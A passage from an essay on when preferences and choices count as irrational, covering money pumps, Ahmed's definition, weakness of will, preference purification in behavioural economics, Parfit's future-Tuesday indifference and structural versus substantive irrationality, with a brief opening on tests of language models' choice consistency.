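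Andrews reports mixed results so far. Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) gave budgets to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. But each task involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews suspects richer tests would reveal more violations. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as, say, an economist or a biotechnology expert made it considerably less consistent. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built money pumps that worked on language models with intransitive preferences. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but fewer in models that did additional reasoning before answering.

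A model may give different answers to the same problem when the wording changes, so a changed answer need not mean a changed preference. Andrews would count such a difference as a violation. But he would not expect a model to be consistent across roles, so he would fix one role for each batch of questions.

He stresses that coherence is not enough for good behaviour. A model could satisfy every axiom, and so act on definite beliefs and a definite utility function, but "both could be terrible". He cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals. He considers the strength of that result contested, because other researchers have since found a good deal of incoherence in such models. He therefore proposes penalising incoherence in training alongside other signals, which would have to supply the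 goals.

### Ahmed's definition

The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks the usual consistency conditions are too strict. In *Rational choice*, he wants a definition of irrationality that would give the irrational person a reason to change, and one she could recognise herself. He follows the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational if he could hope to change it by explaining the theory to the person.

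Ahmed treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and considers sequences of decisions without any chance or ignorance. Let T be a decision tree, meaning a first choice together with all the later choices that it may lead to. T\* is the set of all the outcomes at the ends of its branches. C(T\*) is what the agent would be willing to take if she could choose directly from all of them. C\*(T) is the set of outcomes that she might reach by making her own choices step by step. Her choice function C is rational if and only if, for every possible tree T,

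C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*).

No sequence of decisions can lead the agent to an outcome she would not have chosen from all those available at the start.

His example is a guest at a party who takes the larger of any two amounts of wine she is offered. But if she could choose from all the available amounts at once, she would want exactly one glass. The host offers her a glass and, if she takes it, offers her a second. If she refuses the first she gets none, and if she accepts it she will go on to have two. One glass was available throughout, and she would have picked it from {none, one, two}, but she can't end up with it while she chooses this way. Her dispositions stay the same all evening.

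The man in the bar fails the same test. Suppose he must first either order a lemonade or rule it out. If he rules it out, he then chooses between drinking and going home, and he drinks. So he will end up either with a lemonade or drinking, although he would have gone home if he had chosen from all three options at once. This assumes that drinking and going home are the same outcomes on both menus, which he could dispute by describing them in more detail.

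Ahmed thinks that anyone who fails the test could be talked out of their choices. We can show the guest the tree and point out that she wanted one glass more than any other outcome, and that only her own choices kept her from it. A guest who looks ahead would also want to restrict herself. If the host offers beforehand to pour her only one glass, she will accept because otherwise she won't stop at one, even though the offer adds no outcome that she couldn't already have had. Ahmed allows that someone might understand all this and still take the second glass. She would then have a reason to bind herself even if she couldn't change.

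The argument doesn't tell the guest which disposition to give up. She could reply that she was wrong to want only one glass, and that two are better. She would then have changed one disposition, as Ahmed predicted, but would still drink two glasses. To conclude that the second glass was the mistake, we have to give her choice from the full menu more authority than her choice between one and two.

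### Why some cycles pass

Ahmed's test permits some cyclic preferences. He imagines someone who will accept extra pain for extra money if the cube root of the extra dollars is at least as large as the extra volts. There are three outcomes:

- z₀: no money and no pain
- z₁: $2 and 1 volt
- z₂: $4 and 2 volts

She prefers z₁ to z₀, because the cube root of 2 (about 1.26) is more than 1. She prefers z₂ to z₁ for the same reason. But she prefers z₀ to z₂, because the cube root of 4 (about 1.59) is less than 2, so her preferences form a cycle.

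Now suppose she chooses between two menus, {z₀, z₁} and {z₁, z₂}. She takes z₁ from the first and z₂ from the second, so either way there is another outcome she would have preferred in a straight choice between the two. Ahmed asks what she would have taken from all three. If she would have been content with either z₁ or z₂, she got something she was willing to accept and has nothing to regret. No other arrangement of the three outcomes can trap her either. However they are split into smaller menus, one menu will contain z₁, and from any menu containing z₁ she takes z₁ or z₂.

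She would fail the test if she were willing to take only z₁ from the full menu. Someone could then make her choose between z₀ and the menu {z₁, z₂}. This choice has the same structure as the guest's evening, and she would end up with z₀ or z₂. A cycle of three passes the test only if the agent would accept at least two of the three when all are available.

Most theorists accept that removing other options from a menu shouldn't make an acceptable option unacceptable. The woman who passes violates this principle, because she would take z₁ from the full menu but not once z₀ is gone. Ahmed says of choices like these, "Odd yes – irrational no". His definition still places some constraints on choice. For example, someone who would choose apples over bananas and apples over cherries must be willing to choose apples from all three.

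Gustafsson and Ahmed disagree about what a person with cyclic preferences should do when the dean asks for $20 up front. Ahmed says she should consider all the outcomes still available. If she would not choose A less $20 from the whole set, she should refuse to pay, even though she will then end up with B. Gustafsson answers that she prefers A less $20 to B, so refusing goes against her preferences.

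In *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, Thoma (2024) shows how a rule stated only in terms of preferences could still justify the refusal. One option *covers* another if the agent prefers the first to the second and also prefers the first to everything she prefers the second to. A covers A less $20 because she prefers A and the two compare the same way with B and C. A rule against ending up with covered options would stop the dean, but to follow it the candidate must sometimes choose the one she likes less of two options.

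Ahmed applies his definition to a harder case, Quinn's self-torturer. Once a week for 100 weeks, this man can accept $10,000 in return for a permanent increase in pain too small to notice. If he accepts every time, he ends up a millionaire in constant agony, an outcome he would never have chosen at the start. Ahmed sees nothing irrational in the man's preferring each level of pain, with the added money, to the level before. But to be rational, the man must refuse at some point, and Ahmed's definition allows him to do so at many different points.

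Gustafsson also has a more elaborate pump for people who try to avoid bad outcomes in this way. It uses gambles over A, B, C and slightly worse versions of them. Whatever the agent does at the first step, her later choices will leave her with a gamble that she would not have chosen from all those available. If this pump works, people with cyclic preferences who follow the rule about covered options would also fail Ahmed's test once it includes gambles. Ahmed extends the test this way in an appendix and finds that it then requires something close to the independence principle in Leonard Savage's decision theory, although it did not require transitivity in cases without chance.

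### Whether a cycle only shows a changed mind

Evidence of a cycle usually comes from choices made at different times. Mises attributed such cycles to changing valuations, and Piper (2008), in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, likewise argues that they can't show that anyone has violated transitivity. If her character Cyril chooses F over G, then G over H, and then H over F, we can always infer that he now ranks H above G and G above F.

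In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards had dismissed this kind of argument as a quibble. He said that no experiment on choice can mean anything unless experimenters assume that tastes stay constant during it. Piper doubts that this settles the matter, and it seems to show only that experimenters need the assumption, without giving them a reason to think it true. Mandler makes a related complaint in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004) about economists who let a person's preferences change with what she owns. He says that treating one person as several agents makes many claims about her preferences impossible to test. Many claims about Cyril's preferences would also be impossible to test if he could have a new ranking for every choice.

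Since the puzzle holds the drinker's ranking fixed, Piper's argument raises a doubt only about whether an observer could ever know that the drinker was inconsistent. The drinker could be inconsistent even if no observer could know it.

But Piper also argues, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014), that a cycle can exist only across several occasions. Gustafsson had suggested in an earlier paper that the dean could put all three contracts on the desk at once, and whichever one the candidate picked, she would prefer another. Piper replies that if choices reveal preferences, a single choice among three contracts reveals only which one the candidate likes best.

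This is right about choices people have actually made. But a preference can also be a disposition to choose, and a person can have several dispositions at once, just as a glass can be disposed both to crack in boiling water and to shatter on a stone floor. The candidate can already be disposed to take A over B, B over C and C over A before the dean offers her anything. Ahmed's definition concerns such dispositions, so under it someone can be irrational at a single moment.

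A change of mind also can't explain what happens when the dean asks for his money first. The candidate makes only one transaction, in which she pays $20 and keeps A, and she pays because she expects to go on acting on her current preferences. But somebody who saw only the payment couldn't infer a cycle, since the candidate might have paid to get the dean to leave her alone.

Piper accepts that people can be inconsistent, but she thinks theories of choice need to include the agent's memory. Another of her characters, Winifred, takes F over G and G over H, remembers both rankings, and understands what it is for one thing to rank above another. She can work out that F ranks above H before anyone offers her the pair. If she then takes H over F, she contradicts a conclusion she could already have drawn, and Piper holds that she becomes inconsistent only at that third choice. If Winifred had changed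 her mind, we would expect her to withdraw one of the earlier rankings when reminded of it. Some experimenters have tested people in roughly this way, by showing them their own conflicting choices and asking whether they want to revise any.

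## The view that people can choose against their own preferences

A moderate Humean needs at least two of the man's choices to criticise him, but many of his critics think one evening is enough. They believe that he prefers to go home and could do so, but drinks anyway. They hold his ranking and options fixed and deny premise 1, that he takes the option he ranks highest.

These critics have to treat preference as a state of mind, but the man has several states of mind that bear on the drink. He craves it, he has a view about which evening would be better, and he may wish he didn't have the craving. Philosophers disagree about which of these his act has to match.

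### Hausman's total ranking

Hausman defines a preference as a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks bears on their value to her. The evaluation is subjective because the valuing is hers. Hausman thinks preferences are more like judgements than feelings, so Jill can have reasons for them and can get them wrong. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines this definition closely.

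Romeo acted against his preference only because he had a false belief. The man in the bar knows that he can go home and knows what the drink will do, so Hausman would normally say that the man prefers to drink. Hausman could still criticise the preference itself, because his list of flaws that can distort preferences includes addiction, akrasia, overconfidence and inattention.

The definition doesn't fit the drinker as well as it seems to, because a craving can influence his choice without making him value the drink more. He may regard the craving as a nuisance, like an itch. He could then consider everything he thinks matters, rank going home above drinking, and still drink. Hausman uses one ranking both to predict what people do and to express what they judge best, which works only as long as people do what they judge best.

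### Weakness of will

Philosophers say that someone shows *weakness of will*, or *akrasia*, when he freely does one thing while judging another to be better. Donald Davidson, who had helped to invent the job candidate with cyclic preferences, asked how anyone could do this in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). He found three claims hard to deny:

1. If a person wants to do x more than y, and believes he is free to do either, then he will do x if he intentionally does either.
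2. If a person judges that x would be better than y, then he wants to do x more than y.
3. Some people intentionally do y while believing that they are free to do x and judging that x would be better.

The first two claims seem to rule out the third. Davidson's solution is to distinguish the man's conditional judgement, that going home is better in light of all the reasons he has considered, from his unconditional judgement that drinking is better. The man reasons badly but doesn't contradict himself, like a forecaster who grants that her evidence as a whole favours rain but still concludes that it will stay dry. Davidson's first two claims concern only the unconditional judgement, so the man's behaviour is consistent with them.

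The man violates what Davidson calls the *principle of continence*, that people should do what they judge best given all their relevant reasons. He has a reason to drink, since he will enjoy it. But he had already counted that enjoyment when he judged that going home was better, so it can't also be his reason for ignoring that judgement. This criticism applies to his choice on a single evening and uses a standard that he presumably accepts.

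A person can show weakness of will even when the act isn't bad for him, as drinking might be. In Davidson's example, a man lying in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, all things considered, he would do better to stay where he is, because his teeth are strong and getting up may spoil his sleep. He gets up and brushes them anyway, and Davidson counts this as weakness of will.

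An economist can accept most of this account. She can call the unconditional judgement the man's preference and keep premise 1, provided she admits that he has another ranking which he acted against. Davidson's account may in fact concede too much to her. A man can apparently conclude that going home is better, without any "in the light of", and order a drink. To allow for him, we would have to give up the second claim and say that people don't always want more what they judge better. Hume took this view when he said that a person can prefer his own acknowledged lesser good, although Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in it. (All of this assumes that the man could have gone home, and a strong enough craving might make that false.)

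### Desires about desires

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting a thing from wanting to have, or to act on, a certain desire. He described three drug addicts who all crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict wants to stay off the drug, and wants to act on that desire rather than on his craving. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

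Three drinkers of these kinds could have the same options and choose the same drinks, but only the unwilling one would be acting on a desire that he wants not to act on. Frankfurt was explaining what it is to have free will, not proposing a test of rationality. To use his account as one, we would need a reason to give the desire about desires more authority than the craving. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so the fact that it is about other desires doesn't explain why it should represent what the man really thinks. A man who is ashamed of liking sweet wine because his friends are snobs may wish that his taste for it didn't move him, but he might do better to drop the wish and enjoy the wine.

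The economist Amartya Sen made a similar proposal in "Rational Fools" (1977). He complained that economists use one ranking to stand for a person's interests, his idea of what he should do, and his actual choices. Sen suggested that a person can also rank whole rankings. The man might compare these three:

- R₁: drink ≻ lemonade ≻ go home
- R₂: go home ≻ lemonade ≻ drink
- R₃: lemonade ≻ go home ≻ drink

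He acts on R₁, but he would most like to have R₂, and would rather have R₃ than R₁. This ordering of the rankings is more informative than saying that he wishes he didn't want to drink. If he came to act on R₃ and ordered lemonade every evening, he would have improved by his own standards without reaching the ranking he most wanted. Sen was mainly interested in moral rankings, and his idea doesn't settle which ranking the man ought to act on tonight.

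### Basic desires as the standard

Decision theorists usually think of their subject as a theory of instrumental rationality, which requires people to take the best means to their ends. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that they should judge an agent's acts by her more basic desires for particular features of outcomes, instead of by her preferences over whole outcomes as they do now. The man in the bar might want company, relief from his craving, a good night's sleep and his wife's trust. His preference between the two evenings is at best a summary of how well each would satisfy these desires.

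Such a summary can be wrong. At six o'clock, with the bottles in view, the man may rank drinking first because he has given almost no weight to sleep or to his wife. He then chooses his highest-ranked option, as premise 1 requires, but it is a poor means to what he wants. We can hold his ranking fixed and criticise him for acting on it without faulting any of his basic desires.

Thoma uses this idea to explain why it can be rational to resist temptation. Some philosophers argue that people who resist do better by their own standards over a series of choices, even though each choice goes against their preference at the time. Thoma replies that this argument fails if preferences are the standard. At six the man's preference for drinking gives him no reason to do anything else. But if that preference misrepresents his desires, he has an ordinary reason to go home.

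She treats the money pump similarly. We think the dean's candidate has done badly because she wanted the money she lost, and wanting money is more basic than preferring one whole outcome to another.

Thoma's standard is also more permissive than the usual one. A person's desires may fit more than one ranking, and they don't always require her to take the option she currently ranks first. Thoma concludes that the core requirements of decision theory apply only to people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. So a critic of the drinker has to show that his desires clearly favour going home, because he may do either if they leave the matter open.

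### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Economists have traditionally judged how well off people are by observing their choices and assuming that people are fully rational, as Kőszegi and Rabin point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. An economist who drops this assumption needs another way to judge what would be good for the chooser.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria director who knows that her customers take more of whatever she puts in a prominent place. They advise her to arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves" (whether this also changes what the customers prefer is a separate question). They argue that people often choose badly, meaning that they would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues,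 following Hausman, call this approach *preference purification*. The economist works out what a person would have chosen without these limitations and treats that as what she really prefers.

Infante and colleagues accept that this is reasonable in some cases. Energy companies often sell the same product under different tariffs, and households often fail to pick the cheapest. Nobody doubts that the households would rather pay less, and anyone can rank the tariffs by price without asking them what they value.

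There is no price list to check the drinker's choice against. Thaler and Sunstein would ask what he would do with complete self-control. To answer that he would go home, we must already think that going home is what he is trying to do. A man with complete self-control who thought the evening worth the bad morning would stay and drink.

### Mugs and snacks

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. They gave each student in another group a mug and asked whether she would sell it for the same amounts. Students in both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. At $5, then, a typical chooser would have taken the money and a typical seller would have kept the mug.

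Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. Infante and colleagues agree that the difference seems irrational, but point out that we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Psychologists explain the difference by saying that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, but this doesn't establish which price is correct. Perhaps neither price is a mistake, since students who followed Mandler's rule of keeping what they have could show the same kind of gap.

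Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) found a similar inconsistency in what people choose to eat. They offered workers a free snack for delivery a week later, with healthy options such as apples and unhealthy ones such as Mars bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, and the snacks would arrive at one of the same two times, which made four groups. For either delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier.

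Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar in a week. But the hungry workers may have overrated the Mars bar, or the workers who had just eaten may have underrated it. If the snack was due in the late afternoon, the hungry workers may have predicted more accurately how they would feel when it came.

In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira applies two standards to Norah, a chooser in an example based on this experiment. One standard relies only on choices that stay the same across contexts and times, so it doesn't determine which snack is better for her. The other relies on choices people make after deliberation. Given evidence that people are impulsive when food is at hand and reason more slowly when it is far off, most versions of this standard favour the apple. This answer depends on an added claim about which of Norah's states of mind to trust.

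### A rule for conflicting choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do without such claims. They describe each choice by its menu and its *ancillary conditions*, which are features that may affect what a person chooses but that a planner acting for her should ignore. Examples are when she chooses and which option is labelled the status quo. Roughly, they rank x above y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If she sometimes chooses each, they don't rank the two.

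Suppose a student would sell a mug for no less than $7.12 but, when offered a choice between the mug and money, would take the mug only over amounts up to $3.12. Whether she is selling or choosing, she takes the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, so the rule ranks $10 above the mug and the mug above $2. Between $3.12 and $7.12, her choice depends on how the experimenter puts the question, so the rule gives no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that a ranking of this kind can't contain a cycle, although it needn't be transitive.

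Under the rule, how the drinker's options rank depends on what else he would choose. If he would book a taxi at breakfast to take him home at six, but would drink if he left the choice until six, neither going home nor drinking ranks above the other. If he drinks whenever he can, drinking ranks higher, even if he says he wants to stop.

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to set aside some choices, such as those that somebody has manipulated. An economist who discarded what the man does at six would conclude that going home ranks higher. But Bernheim and Rangel also describe the opposite view, that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is near and think about it too coldly from a distance. An economist who held that view would instead discard his choice of the taxi. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this disagreement, so they would keep both choices and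 accept the gap in the ranking.

### Why more choices would not settle it

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin are more hopeful about identifying mistakes, as long as economists make some assumptions. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they count an act as a mistake if the person would not have done it had he been able to assess all its relevant consequences. Suppose a man can bet on a fair coin to win either $10 if it lands heads or $8 if it lands tails, and he chooses tails. If we assume that he always wants more money, he must mistakenly think that tails is more likely. The inference depends on that assumption, since he might enjoy winning on tails.

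Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008) that without such assumptions, choices can never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) illustrates the argument with a man who splits some money equally with a partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happier if somebody else gave him all of it, since he would have the money without the guilt. We can't find out by letting him choose whether this happens, because then he would be responsible for the division again.

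Bernheim also shows that models can agree about every choice and disagree about which choices are mistakes. He uses a common model of people who don't keep to their plans. On day k, such a person maximises

u(cₖ) + β[δu(cₖ₊₁) + δ²u(cₖ₊₂) + …],

where u(cₖ) is the enjoyment she gets on day k, δ discounts each further day of delay, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything after today.

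Let β be ½ and δ be 1. Suppose that a drink this evening is worth 6 to the man tonight and costs him 10 tomorrow, and that going home is worth 0. Tonight the drink has a value of 6 − ½ × 10 = 1, so he drinks. Yesterday both the pleasure and the cost lay in the future, so the drink had a value of ½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2, and he planned to go home. Three of Bernheim's interpretations fit these choices equally well:

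- *He is biased towards the present.* His real preferences give every day equal weight, so the drink is worth 6 − 10 = −4, and drinking is the mistake.
- *He worries too much about the distant future.* His real preferences halve the weight with each day of delay. Tonight the drink is worth 6 − ½ × 10 = 1, so he is right to drink. Yesterday it was worth ½ × 6 − ¼ × 10 = ½, so he should have planned to drink, and the plan to go home was the mistake.
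- *He has two selves who bargain.* One gives every day equal weight and values the drink at −4. The other cares only about tonight and values it at 6. With equal bargaining power they arrive at the average, which is 1. The drink is then a compromise, and neither self has misjudged anything.

The three interpretations predict the same choices in every situation, so watching the man for longer won't help us choose between them. Anyone who infers an agent's goals from its policy (its rule for acting in each situation) has a similar problem. Bernheim thinks psychologists and neuroscientists may be able to identify the man's different motives, but he doesn't see how they could tell economists which of those motives to call the man's preferences.

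### The rational agent inside

Kőszegi and Rabin's argument allows that the man may have real preferences that are merely hard to discover, but Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have real preferences. Thaler and Sunstein's method can guide the cafeteria director only if customers' purified preferences don't depend on where she puts the food. Economists who use the method must therefore assume that each customer could form consistent preferences if errors didn't interfere. Infante and colleagues say that this amounts to imagining an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell, though they don't accuse anyone of believing in one literally. They object that economists use psychology to explain people's errors but give no psychological explanation of the rationality they assume lies underneath.

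Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues argue that this theory does not show that the slow system is the inner agent, because nothing in it implies that the slow system has complete and consistent preferences of its own. The slow system probably evolved later than the fast one, and its main role may be to help when the fast one runs into difficulty.

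They also question whether removing errors would make choices consistent. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. The imaginary SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health, but his reasons may still not settle how much weight to give health against enjoyment. If so, he violates no principle of reasoning by choosing, as Joe does, whichever is more prominent.

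If SuperReasoner had to rank the two anyway, he could make up a ranking and keep to it, but we would have no reason to think that Joe had preferred things in that order all along. The decision theorist Leonard Savage once noticed that his choices between two pairs of gambles violated his own axioms, and after some thought he reversed one of the choices. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to think that he had found the only correct way to remove the inconsistency.

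### Hausman's reply

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions these criticisms and distinguishes his own view from the behavioural economists'. He thinks a person's preferences are evidence about her well-being, some better than others, but that her well-being doesn't consist in satisfying them, even once they have been purified.

Hausman supposes that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so we can say that he really prefers the fruit. Hausman thinks we can reach this conclusion from an account of what matters most to the actual Joe, which Joe can confirm or dispute, without positing an inner agent. Hausman also suggests experimenters could find out what people prefer by presenting the options without bias.

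In their reply, also called *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) fill in the story differently. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, facing the cake, he decides that this is an occasion to be spontaneous. Later, in front of the mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets it. But if he had discovered in the cafeteria that he couldn't afford the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which judgement represents him doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

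They are equally doubtful about unbiased experiments. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two options or to say how much money each is worth to her. Neither method is obviously biased, yet for some pairs of options people tend to choose one and put a higher price on the other.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification in another way. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns how their attitudes fit together. He argues that economists can explain the idea behind purification in structural terms, without assuming an inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't guarantee that purification has a single result. For example, the student with two prices for her mug could become consistent by raising one or by lowering the other.

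Hausman's reply is more convincing when the drinker's judgement stays the same than when it changes. Suppose the man says at breakfast that going home would be better, and says so again at six with the glass in his hand. Unlike Joe's, his judgement hasn't changed with his surroundings, so we can say that he acted against it without deciding which of two judgements is really his. This is weakness of will as Davidson described it. But if he sincerely thinks at six that the evening is worth a bad morning, and sincerely thinks the opposite at breakfast, he never acts against the judgement he holds at the time. His regret the next morning doesn't show that his judgement at six was the mistaken one.

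## The view that some preferences are irrational in themselves

Suppose the man in the bar thinks, at breakfast and again at six, that the evening is worth the bad morning. He drinks every night, whatever his other options are, and doesn't regret it. His choices are consistent and he isn't weak-willed. An anti-Humean can still call him irrational for ranking drinking highest.

In *What's Special about Humeanism*, Hubin separates two claims that Humeans make. *Pure instrumentalism* is the claim that anyone who has a reason to pursue an end also has a reason to take the means to it. Hubin considers this close to indisputable. The *thesis of desire-based reasons* is the claim that a person's reasons come ultimately from what she wants, values or cares about. To hold that some preferences are irrational in themselves, the anti-Humean has to reject the second claim, but she can keep the first.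 In her view, a person has a reason to protect his health whether or not he cares about it.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. He would rather have an agonising operation on Tuesday than a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much each would hurt and that he will be the one to feel it. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone would.

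His preferences on Monday are consistent. He adds up how good or bad each future day will feel, multiplying Tuesdays by 0 and all other days by 1. If the operation would score −9 on Tuesday and −2 on Wednesday, he counts it as 0 × −9 = 0 on Tuesday and −2 on Wednesday, so he books Tuesday. Ranking options by their totals always produces a complete and transitive ranking.

Parfit thinks the man is irrational anyway, because he prefers the worse of two pains and all he can say for his preference is that the pain will come on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. A similar exception in someone's beliefs would look irrational too. If a chemist thought that copper conducts electricity on every day but Tuesday, with no evidence that Tuesdays are different, she would seem irrational even if her beliefs were consistent. A Humean will answer that the chemist is making a claim about copper, which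 can be false, while the man isn't making a claim about anything.

Even someone who agrees with Parfit may hesitate to call the drinker irrational. The drinker gets a pleasant evening in return for his bad morning, whereas the man with the operation gets nothing for the extra pain. A critic of the drinker therefore also has to judge how much the evening is worth.

### Street's reply

As Parfit describes him, the man reverses his preference every week. On Monday he would pay to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, when he fully cares about the pain, he would pay to move it back. A clinic could charge him for both changes and leave him with his original appointment. So perhaps he seems irrational because he keeps reversing his preference, and his indifference to Tuesdays would be harmless if it were constant.

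Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) defends the man, and Richard Chappell's blog post "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) examines her defence. In one of the two versions of the story that Street distinguishes, the man's attitude changes at midnight, so on Tuesday he tries to undo what he arranged earlier in the week. Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over the body each Tuesday, so the man might be wronging somebody by booking the operation, which is a different fault from irrationality.

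In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, keeps the same ranking all week, as the puzzle about the drinker requires. On Tuesday Indy cares as little about that day's pain as he did on Monday. He feels the operation, but it doesn't distress him, much as a Buddhist monk might be detached from the pain of hot coals. He has no regrets on Tuesday or Wednesday. Once we picture him in this much detail, it is no longer obvious that he has made a mistake.

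Chappell objects that Indy may not really be suffering on Tuesdays. If he isn't, he has only the ordinary preference for having pains when they won't bother him. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Parfit's man, by contrast, is supposed to care about the day itself.

Chappell therefore proposes a test. Indy must choose whether a machine will give him intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering will feel exactly as it would on any other day, and the experimenters will trick him into thinking it is Wednesday if that is necessary to make it feel the same. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

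The test removes Indy's calm as a reason for thinking him sane. But Chappell's verdict on a man who chooses Tuesday rests on intuition, and Street needn't share it. She thinks a person's reasons depend on their own values, so she could find the choice horrifying and still deny that he has overlooked a reason. She would then have to say that on Monday the man has no reason to avoid suffering he will hate when it comes, unless she counts desires he doesn't yet have.

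### Structural and substantive irrationality

Philosophers call people *structurally irrational* when their attitudes don't fit together, and *substantively irrational* when their reasons don't support their attitudes. The dean's job candidate, whose preferences are circular, is structurally irrational. If Parfit is right, the man who books the Tuesday operation is substantively irrational. Moderate Humeans accept only structural criticism. If structural irrationality turned out to be a special case of substantive irrationality, they would be relying on a kind of criticism they reject.

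Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter think it is a special case. Fink (2023) sets out their argument in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*. Suppose a woman believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed. She can't have sufficient evidence for both, so she has decisive reason to give up at least one of these beliefs. We can tell this without knowing her evidence. For Lord and Kiesewetter, attitudes are structurally irrational when having them together guarantees a failure to respond to decisive reasons. They can treat weakness of will similarly. If the drinker has sufficient evidence that he ought to go home, he has decisive reason to intend to go. If he lacks that evidence, he has decisive reason not to believe that he ought to.

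In Fink's counterexample, someone intends to heal from a deep trauma and also intends not to smoke. She believes, on good evidence, that she can't heal without smoking. Her reasons permit each intention and the belief, so she isn't violating a decisive reason. Yet she is structurally irrational, because she doesn't intend what she thinks her goal requires. The job candidate's case may present the same difficulty. If nobody can say exactly how much salary a higher rank is worth, her reasons might permit each of her three preferences on its own.

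Alex Worsnip explains structural irrationality without mentioning reasons. On his account, attitudes are incoherent when, by their nature, they dispose anyone who has them to give up at least one on becoming fully aware of having them all. For example, a man who notices that he intends both to go to the bar and not to go will normally drop one of these intentions.

Weakness of will is awkward for Worsnip's account, since most philosophers think that people can knowingly keep acting against their own judgement. He replies that the disposition is weaker in this case, so the person is less incoherent. Fink also thinks that the account condemns too much. Someone may want to go skiing without forming any belief about what she wants. She would form the belief as soon as she became aware of the desire, so Worsnip would have to call her irrational until then.

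In Fink's own account, attitudes are structurally irrational when they can't all succeed. A belief succeeds only if it is true. A preference that depends on a comparison succeeds only if the comparison is correct. If somebody prefers cherries to blueberries, blueberries to strawberries and strawberries to cherries, each time because she thinks the first fruit is sweeter, at least one of her preferences must fail. (Fink later adds that the person must be able to see that they can't all succeed.)

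The man who books the Tuesday operation is not structurally irrational on any of these accounts. But if Lord and Kiesewetter are right and his future pain gives him a reason to avoid it, he and the job candidate have the same basic failing of not responding to their reasons. If Worsnip or Fink is right, a moderate Humean can criticise the candidate without criticising the man, although Broome argues that consistency itself requires limits on the content of preferences. The moderate Humean could also accept what Lord and Kiesewetter say about structure and add that all reasons come from desires. A man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays would then have no reason to avoid pain on them.

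### How much of the dispute is about the word

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes to reserve the word "irrational" for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements, such as someone who goes on believing something he judges he has good reason to reject. If someone's attitudes match his judgements but he has judged badly, Scanlon would say that he is mistaken about his reasons. On this view, the drinker who stays when he thinks he should go home is irrational, but the drinker who thinks the evening is worth it is at most mistaken, and so is the man who books the Tuesday operation.

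Scanlon's proposal fits much of how people talk. A historian who gives too much weight to an unreliable letter has made a mistake, but her colleagues wouldn't usually call her irrational. The proposal also limits the charge of irrationality to faults that people can recognise by their own standards, as Ahmed wanted a definition to do. But most people would want a stronger word than "mistaken" for a man who chooses agony because of the day of the week.

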